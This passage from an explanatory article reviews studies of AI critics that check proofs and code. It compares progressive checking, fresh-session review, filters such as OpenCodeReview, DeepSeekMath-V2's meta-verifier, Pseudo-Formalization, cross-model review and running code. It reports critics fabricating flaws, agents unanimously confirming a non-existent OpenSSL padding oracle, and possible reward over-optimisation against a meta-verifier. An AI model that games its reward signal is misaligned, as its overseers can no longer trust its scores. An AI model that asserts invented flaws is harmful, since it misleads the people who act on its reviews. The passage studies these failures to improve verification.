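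If GPT-5-mini's 20 cases are typical, the 14.3% of supposedly correct proofs that it rejected consist of about 7% with critical errors, 4% with minor ones and 3% with no real error. The benchmark would then penalize the progressive method for finding flaws that the human graders missed, and credit a single check for accepting the same proofs.

The team didn't report a similar review of the proofs that a single check rejected, so it's unclear from the correction how much the difference between the methods would change. It also didn't review rejections of flawed proofs this way, so a critic that rejected a flawed proof for an invented reason still counted as right.

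Qwen's balanced F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.79, the largest improvement in the cost comparison, but in the manual review, nearly all of its sampled rejections of correct proofs rested on fabricated flaws. A developer who needs only a rough filter might accept that, but giving the critiques to a person, or to another model that will revise the proof, would pass on many false claims.

Huang and colleagues tested that last use with a stronger critic. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, checked them and revised them until its check found no error. People graded the final solutions out of 42 points:

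| Method | Score | Equivalent output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Solution without checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| Simple verification with 12 checks | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive verification | 22 | 985,000 |

The progressive method scored higher than the simple one at lower cost, so the critic's false objections did not prevent useful revisions. However, each method produced only one final solution per problem, so a difference of a few points could be luck. The experiment also has no control that spends a similar budget on more solutions without critiques. The score on the fifth problem fell from 6 to 4 with either form of checking. In a second experiment on 12 harder competition problems, some revisions turned correct solutions into wrong ones, but final accuracy was still significantly higher than initial accuracy.

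## Checking each flagged flaw with new evidence

Voting measures how often a critic makes a claim, which is only indirect evidence that the claim is true. A two-stage design instead tests each claim. One pass lists candidate flaws generously, and a checker then examines each one and drops those that fail. Because the checker can usually only delete claims, the listing pass limits recall.

In the example of five critiques of a program with 4 real flaws, the union rule kept 3.88 real flaws and 8.19 fabricated ones. Three imaginary checkers would do the following to that list:

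| Checker | Real claims passed | Fabricated claims passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Guessing | 80% | 80% | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Weak | 80% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Strong | 80% | 10% | 0.78 | 0.79 |

All three checkers lose a fifth of the real flaws. The gain in precision depends on the ratio of the two pass rates, because passing the check multiplies the odds that a claim is real by that ratio. The strong checker's ratio is 8, which gives it clearly better precision than the 2-of-5 rule (0.67) at almost the same recall (0.81).

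Even the model that wrote the claims might achieve a ratio above 1 when checking them. *DeepSeekMath-V2* argues that deciding whether an alleged issue exists is easier than finding issues, and that models learn it from fewer examples. But the same model will probably confirm a mistake that comes from a gap in its knowledge. Removing that kind of fabricated flaw requires information the critic lacked when it wrote the claim, such as another model's knowledge or the result of running the code.

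### The same model, in the old session and in a new one

Asking the model to look again, in the same conversation, adds the least. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6, which reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts of its own, each with five planted errors. The reviewer saw a different amount of context in each condition:

| Review | What the reviewer sees | Correct findings per item | False findings per item | Precision | Recall |
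|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, same session | whole conversation | 1.4 | 4.2 | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Second review, same session | conversation and first review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.0% | 22.7% |
| New session with the request | original request and the item | 1.1 | 3.2 | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| New session without the request | the item only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 31.5% | 27.1% |

The second review in the same session was about as long as a single review but had fewer correct findings and more false ones. A new session that saw only the item found nearly as many planted errors as a single review in the original session, with about a quarter fewer false findings. Taken at face value, the new session improved the trade-off between recall and false findings.

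The evidence supports only part of this. Song later excluded one of the three runs of the single review because 92% of its finding descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Without that run, the new session's F1 is not significantly higher than the single review's (p = 0.26), and it ranked first in only one of three runs. The new session did score significantly higher than the second review in the same session (p = 0.004). The drop from the first review to the second was not significant in the run that Song tested. A developer who wants a second review is therefore better off opening a new session for it, but the gain over reviewing once is uncertain.

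Song suggests that the old conversation biases the model toward defending its work. In experiments that Song cites, models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they were presented as someone else's. In all four conditions, however, each reviewer wrote its own list of flaws, so the results don't give the pass rates of a checker that must accept or reject existing claims.

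### A filter that sees only the changed lines

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a filter, built at Alibaba for code review. Agents explore a repository and comment on a proposed change. The same language model then checks the comments in a separate call, with the changed lines but nothing else from the repository. It deletes a comment only if those lines directly contradict it. It keeps comments that depend on code elsewhere, since the agent may have read that code. If the filter's output is unreadable, the system keeps every comment.

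These rules preserve recall, but they also keep some fabricated flaws. Nearly half of the false comments that Zeng and colleagues read didn't account for the surrounding code, and a filter without access to that code can't refute most of those comments.

Li and colleagues compared the whole system with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, on 200 code changes with 1,505 known issues. An unmatched comment is one that corresponds to none of these issues:

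| Model | System | Issues matched | Unmatched comments | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 301 | 588 | 20.0% | 33.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 435 | 5,545 | 28.9% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 176 | 289 | 11.7% | 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 191 | 1,009 | 12.7% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 234 | 494 | 15.5% | 32.1% |
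| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 74 | 192 | 4.9% | 27.8% |

With Opus 4.6, OpenCodeReview has much higher precision than Claude Code but lower recall, so it may be trading false positives for missed flaws. Deleting Claude Code's comments at random until 301 matches remained would leave about 3,800 unmatched comments, so OpenCodeReview does far better than random deletion. But these two results can't rule out that a good filter on Claude Code's own comments would have done just as well.

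The other two pairs are more informative. With Opus 4.8, the two systems had nearly the same recall, but OpenCodeReview made 720 fewer unmatched comments and only 15 fewer matches. With GPT-5.5, it beat Codex on both measures. It also used fewer tokens in both cases. With Opus 4.8, it used about 352,000 per change, while the other system used 2.06 million. At these settings, OpenCodeReview as a whole therefore achieved a better trade-off between recall and unmatched comments than its rivals.

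Li and colleagues credit the filter for OpenCodeReview's high precision, but they don't report a run with the filter switched off. OpenCodeReview also selects files by fixed rules, assigns one agent to each file, and limits what the agents' tools return, any of which may also affect precision.

### A verifier trained to ask whether the error exists

The developers of *DeepSeekMath-V2* trained a model specifically for the checking step. Mathematicians graded a proof checker's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether the alleged issues existed and justified the checker's score for the proof. A *meta-verifier* learned to reproduce these grades, and the developers added it to the proof checker's training reward:

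reward = format × accuracy of the proof score × meta-verifier's grade

The format term is 1 if the analysis has the required layout and 0 otherwise. Because the terms multiply, an analysis that gives a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason no longer earns full reward. The average grade from the meta-verifier rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed equally accurate. This suggests fewer fabricated flaws, though some of the rise could be reward over-optimisation, since the checker had just been trained to get high grades from the same meta-verifier.

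The meta-verifier also serves as a separate second stage in a procedure for labeling new proofs automatically. The proof checker writes n analyses of a proof. Each analysis that reports an issue goes through m meta-checks and counts only if a majority confirm it. If at least k confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported issue is confirmed, the proof is labeled correct. Any other proof is sent to a human expert or dropped from the dataset.

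This procedure lists issues liberally and uses a majority vote only to confirm them. Voting at the listing stage would discard errors that most analyses miss, but it works well for confirmation if a single meta-check is usually right. If each meta-check judges an alleged error correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five independent meta-checks will be right 94% of the time. The procedure entirely replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training. The developers report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no agreement rate.

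Nie and colleagues separate the two jobs in a similar way, so they can allocate compute to each independently. They also attach their validator to other proof checkers, including the one described next.

### Rewriting a proof into blocks

Pseudo-Formalization, which Barkallah and colleagues published in May 2026, changes the text that the checker reads. In formal languages such as Lean, every lemma states its assumptions and a compiler can check each lemma separately. Translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months or years. A pseudo-formal proof keeps this modular structure but is written in ordinary mathematical prose.

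Each block of the proof is a triple (P, c, π) of premises, conclusion and the proof that leads from one to the other. One graph records which blocks use which conclusions. It can't contain a loop, since that would be a circular argument. A second graph records which blocks inherit assumptions from others, so an assumption like "let S be a vector space" has to be stated only once.

On competition problems the method runs as follows:

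1. A model rewrites the proof into blocks, with instructions not to repair it. Further calls compare each block with the original. If a block claims more or less than the original did, the model rewrites the proof again, up to three attempts in total.
2. A separate call checks each block. It sees the block's premises and proof and the statements of the results that the block uses. It takes those results as correct and asks only whether this proof establishes this conclusion.
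3. A *calibrator* receives the reported errors, the rewritten proof and the original. It discards errors that only the rewriting introduced and objections too minor for the chosen level of strictness. It can also add errors that the block checks missed.
4. The procedure repeats k times, and an error stays if any run reports it, as in pessimistic verification.

Step 4 slides the operating point toward higher recall and lower precision. Any outward movement has to come from the first three steps.

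A solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad shows what the blocks are for. An early result established that a set S can't contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the early result and has members of both signs. In a long proof the two passages are far apart, and a reader can easily remember the earlier result as stronger than it was. The block check had the exact statement next to the proof that misused it, and flagged the error.

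Barkallah and colleagues also prove that if the blocks and their nesting stay below a fixed size, the input each call needs stays below a fixed length, however long the whole proof is. This matters because models tend to perform worse on longer inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a faithful rewriting.

#### Results on three sets of proofs

The new method had a better precision–recall curve for individual steps than a direct judge, which reads the original proof in one call and lists the errors. The comparison used GPT-5.4 mini on the 200 competition solutions in Hard2Verify. After eight runs, both methods found around 90% of the incorrect steps, but the new method flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

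The method did not dominate when the team scored verdicts on whole proofs, where its recall was much higher but its precision was not always higher. The two results are compatible because a sound proof counts as one false rejection whether it has one false flag or five. A method can make fewer false claims in total and still spread them over more sound proofs. A developer who only wants to accept or reject proofs would therefore gain less than one who shows the claims to a reader.

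The second benchmark, ArxivMathGradingBench, has 100 research papers with 109 errors that their authors later corrected. The method again found more of the known errors with fewer unmatched claims, although after eight runs both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors. The labels give only the location of each error, so a claim can count as correct even if it points to the right theorem for the wrong reason. The unmatched claims may also include real errors the authors never mentioned.

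The third benchmark, FirstProofGradingBench, fixes both problems. It uses referee reports in which mathematicians explained what was wrong, as well as where, in AI-written proofs of research problems. The team used GPT-5.5 with web search for both methods. One run of Pseudo-Formalization had a recall of 0.66 at a precision of 0.77, while the direct judge had a recall of 0.54 at a precision of 0.76.

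But this benchmark has only 16 proofs, 3 of them correct, and 24 errors. The two recalls correspond to finding about 16 and 13 errors. If the errors are treated as independent, the 95% intervals run from roughly 47% to 82% and from 35% to 72%. Even if the method found every error that the direct judge found plus three more, that difference could easily be chance. The team also kept only proofs on which all referees agreed, which probably excluded borderline cases. The result supports the method mainly because the differences on the two larger benchmarks are in the same direction.

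#### Which step does the work

The team tested the method on Hard2Verify by removing one step at a time. Skipping the comparison with the original lowered performance slightly and cut the cost by about a quarter. A single judge given the rewritten proof, without separate block checks, still beat the direct judge on the original proof, so the rewriting helps by itself.

Removing the calibrator's judgment hurt performance the most. The reduced version received the same flags from the block checks but accepted them all, and its curve fell below the direct judge's. Of the results in these studies, this comes closest to a clean test of the second stage. It suggests that listing possible flaws generously without checking them is worse than not splitting the work.

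However, the calibrator has to mark later steps that rely on an earlier error as well as filter flags. Hard2Verify counts those steps as incorrect, but a block check assumes that earlier results are correct. Part of the damage may therefore come from missing those steps rather than from letting false flags through.

The comparison does not hold compute equal. A typical solution has about ten blocks, so if the first rewriting passes, a run takes about 22 calls (one to rewrite, ten to compare, ten to check and one to calibrate), while the direct judge takes one. Extra calls alone don't seem to explain the advantage, though. When the team had a model check each original step in a separate call with the full solution in view, this method needed about 56 calls per solution to match the recall of one direct-judge call. On the refereed proofs, repeating the direct judge added almost no recall, while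 more runs of Pseudo-Formalization raised its recall from 0.66 to 0.71.

### A different model

A model from another developer brings different knowledge and, one hopes, different mistakes. In the later experiment on the same 30 items, Song added three outside reviewers. These are the results when every reviewer saw only the item itself:

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
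| Claude Opus 4.6 (the author), new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

Across the four reviewers, precision falls each time recall rises, as it would for a single critic at four settings. GPT-5.4 gains a lot of recall for a small loss of precision, but its F1 was not significantly higher than the author model's. The averages also don't show how much the results varied by kind of material. On code, the author model's F1 was 40.7% and GPT-5.4's was 29.8%, while on tutorials the author model's was 24.5% and GPT-5.4's was 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

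A pair of different models found more planted errors than two reviews by the author model, which adds to the pool of candidate flaws. But a second model's opinion can fail badly as a check on existing claims. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) audited a system that verified AI answers claim by claim. Fewer than half of the claims that its verifier rejected were wrong. In 113 cases, a second verifier had also rejected a claim that the audit found no fault with. Acting on the rejections also did harm, because the corrections introduced a third of the errors that remained at the end.

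The reviewer's severity ratings don't help much in deciding what to check first. The outside models in Song's study rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones, so a major or critical rating multiplies the odds that a finding is correct by only 1.3. The author model gave that rating to 54.5% of its correct findings and 28.2% of its false ones, a factor of 1.9.

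### Running the code

*Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which AI agents agreed on a flaw without evidence. Teams of agents searched for security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and reported a *padding oracle* in the part that handles encrypted messages. In a padding oracle attack, someone sends many altered messages and learns from each response whether the decrypted padding (filler bytes with a fixed format) was valid, which gradually reveals the secret. More than 80 agents took part, and ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, unanimously confirmed the flaw.

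Then a separate agent, with no knowledge of the discussion, compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so an attacker would have learned nothing and the flaw did not exist.

The agents had all assumed that valid padding means the library has recovered the real key. That is true of the original message, but an attacker's altered message with valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails the next integrity check just as invalid padding does. The reviewers had read the same code and reasoned from it in the same way, so each additional vote repeated the assumption without testing it. This fabricated flaw had a pass rate of 100% with every reviewer who only read the code and 0% with the one who ran it.

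The agents also unanimously but wrongly dismissed an overflow bug in another library, arguing that an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. After a person overrode them, an agent with a different task found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the bug received an official vulnerability number.

One case can't show how often running the code changes the outcome, but OpenAI's work on code review comes closer. Trębacz and colleagues had people evaluate reviews of recent commits to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving the same model access to the repository and the ability to run code reduced both missed issues and false alarms, so training can't explain the improvement.

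Trębacz and colleagues report that dedicated training for code review improved the results further, and that the trained model's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Their plotted comparison of GPT-5.1-Codex with GPT-5 mixes the effects of training and access, because the newer model also had repository access and special scaffolding. Comparing GPT-5 with and without access gives cleaner evidence about access, but it doesn't separate reading the repository from running the code. Reading might account for most of the improvement, since so many false comments come from ignoring code outside the change.

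Tests take a lot of work, so it makes sense to run a lighter check first. *Mjolnir* (2026), a system that looks for vulnerabilities in firmware and chip designs, has an agent try to refute each finding. Another agent writes an exploit for each finding that survives and runs it in the project's own test setup, and the reviewing agent then inspects the output. Each stage closes some findings, so fewer reach the exploit test.

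Adding a reading check before the test reduces the number of tests but lowers recall. Suppose 20 of 100 claims are real, and the test confirms 80% of real claims and 5% of false ones. Testing everything leaves 16 real claims and 4 false ones. If a reading check first passes 90% of real claims and 40% of false ones, only 50 claims need a test, and about 14.4 real and 1.6 false ones survive. Precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the number of tests halves, but the developer loses another 1.6 real flaws. Each further stage multiplies recall by its pass rate for real claims, so a long chain of checks can discard most of the real flaws the first pass found.

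A test also has to measure the right thing. In one *Refute-or-Promote* campaign, a program meant to demonstrate a leak in an encryption library detected its own calculation instead, so it confirmed a flaw that didn't exist. Many claims, such as a complaint that a tutorial is misleading, can't be checked by running code.

### A person as the filter

McAleese and colleagues found that contractors who started from a CriticGPT critique mostly filtered its comments, keeping or deleting them more often than they reworded them or added new ones.

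Contractors working alone wrote critiques with far fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems than any model's, but they made fewer comments and missed more flaws. When they could see CriticGPT's comments, they wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques, with a rate of spurious claims between their unaided rate and CriticGPT's.

Even random deletion would improve the score for spurious claims, since the raters' form penalizes long critiques. If each of four comments has a 10% chance of being spurious, deleting one at random lowers the chance of at least one spurious comment from 34% to 27%. But random deletion would also have removed real flaws. Since the teams' critiques stayed about as comprehensive as the model's, the contractors must have recognized many of the bad comments, which is why the teams got beyond the frontier the models reached alone.

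The contractors could run the code and consult reference manuals, and the experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from those tools rather than their own judgment. If most of it came from the tools, a model that can run code might now do much of the same filtering at far lower cost.

People are also worst at catching fabricated flaws that are hard to check, such as false claims about a library they don't know. And a person who reads the critic's argument before forming a view is not checking independently. When a fact-checker was wrong, its reasoning and verdict misled Google DeepMind's raters, but its evidence alone did not. Reviewers might therefore filter flagged flaws better if the critic gave them a failing test or the relevant page of the manual, without an argument or a verdict. Nobody appears to have tested this with code critiques.
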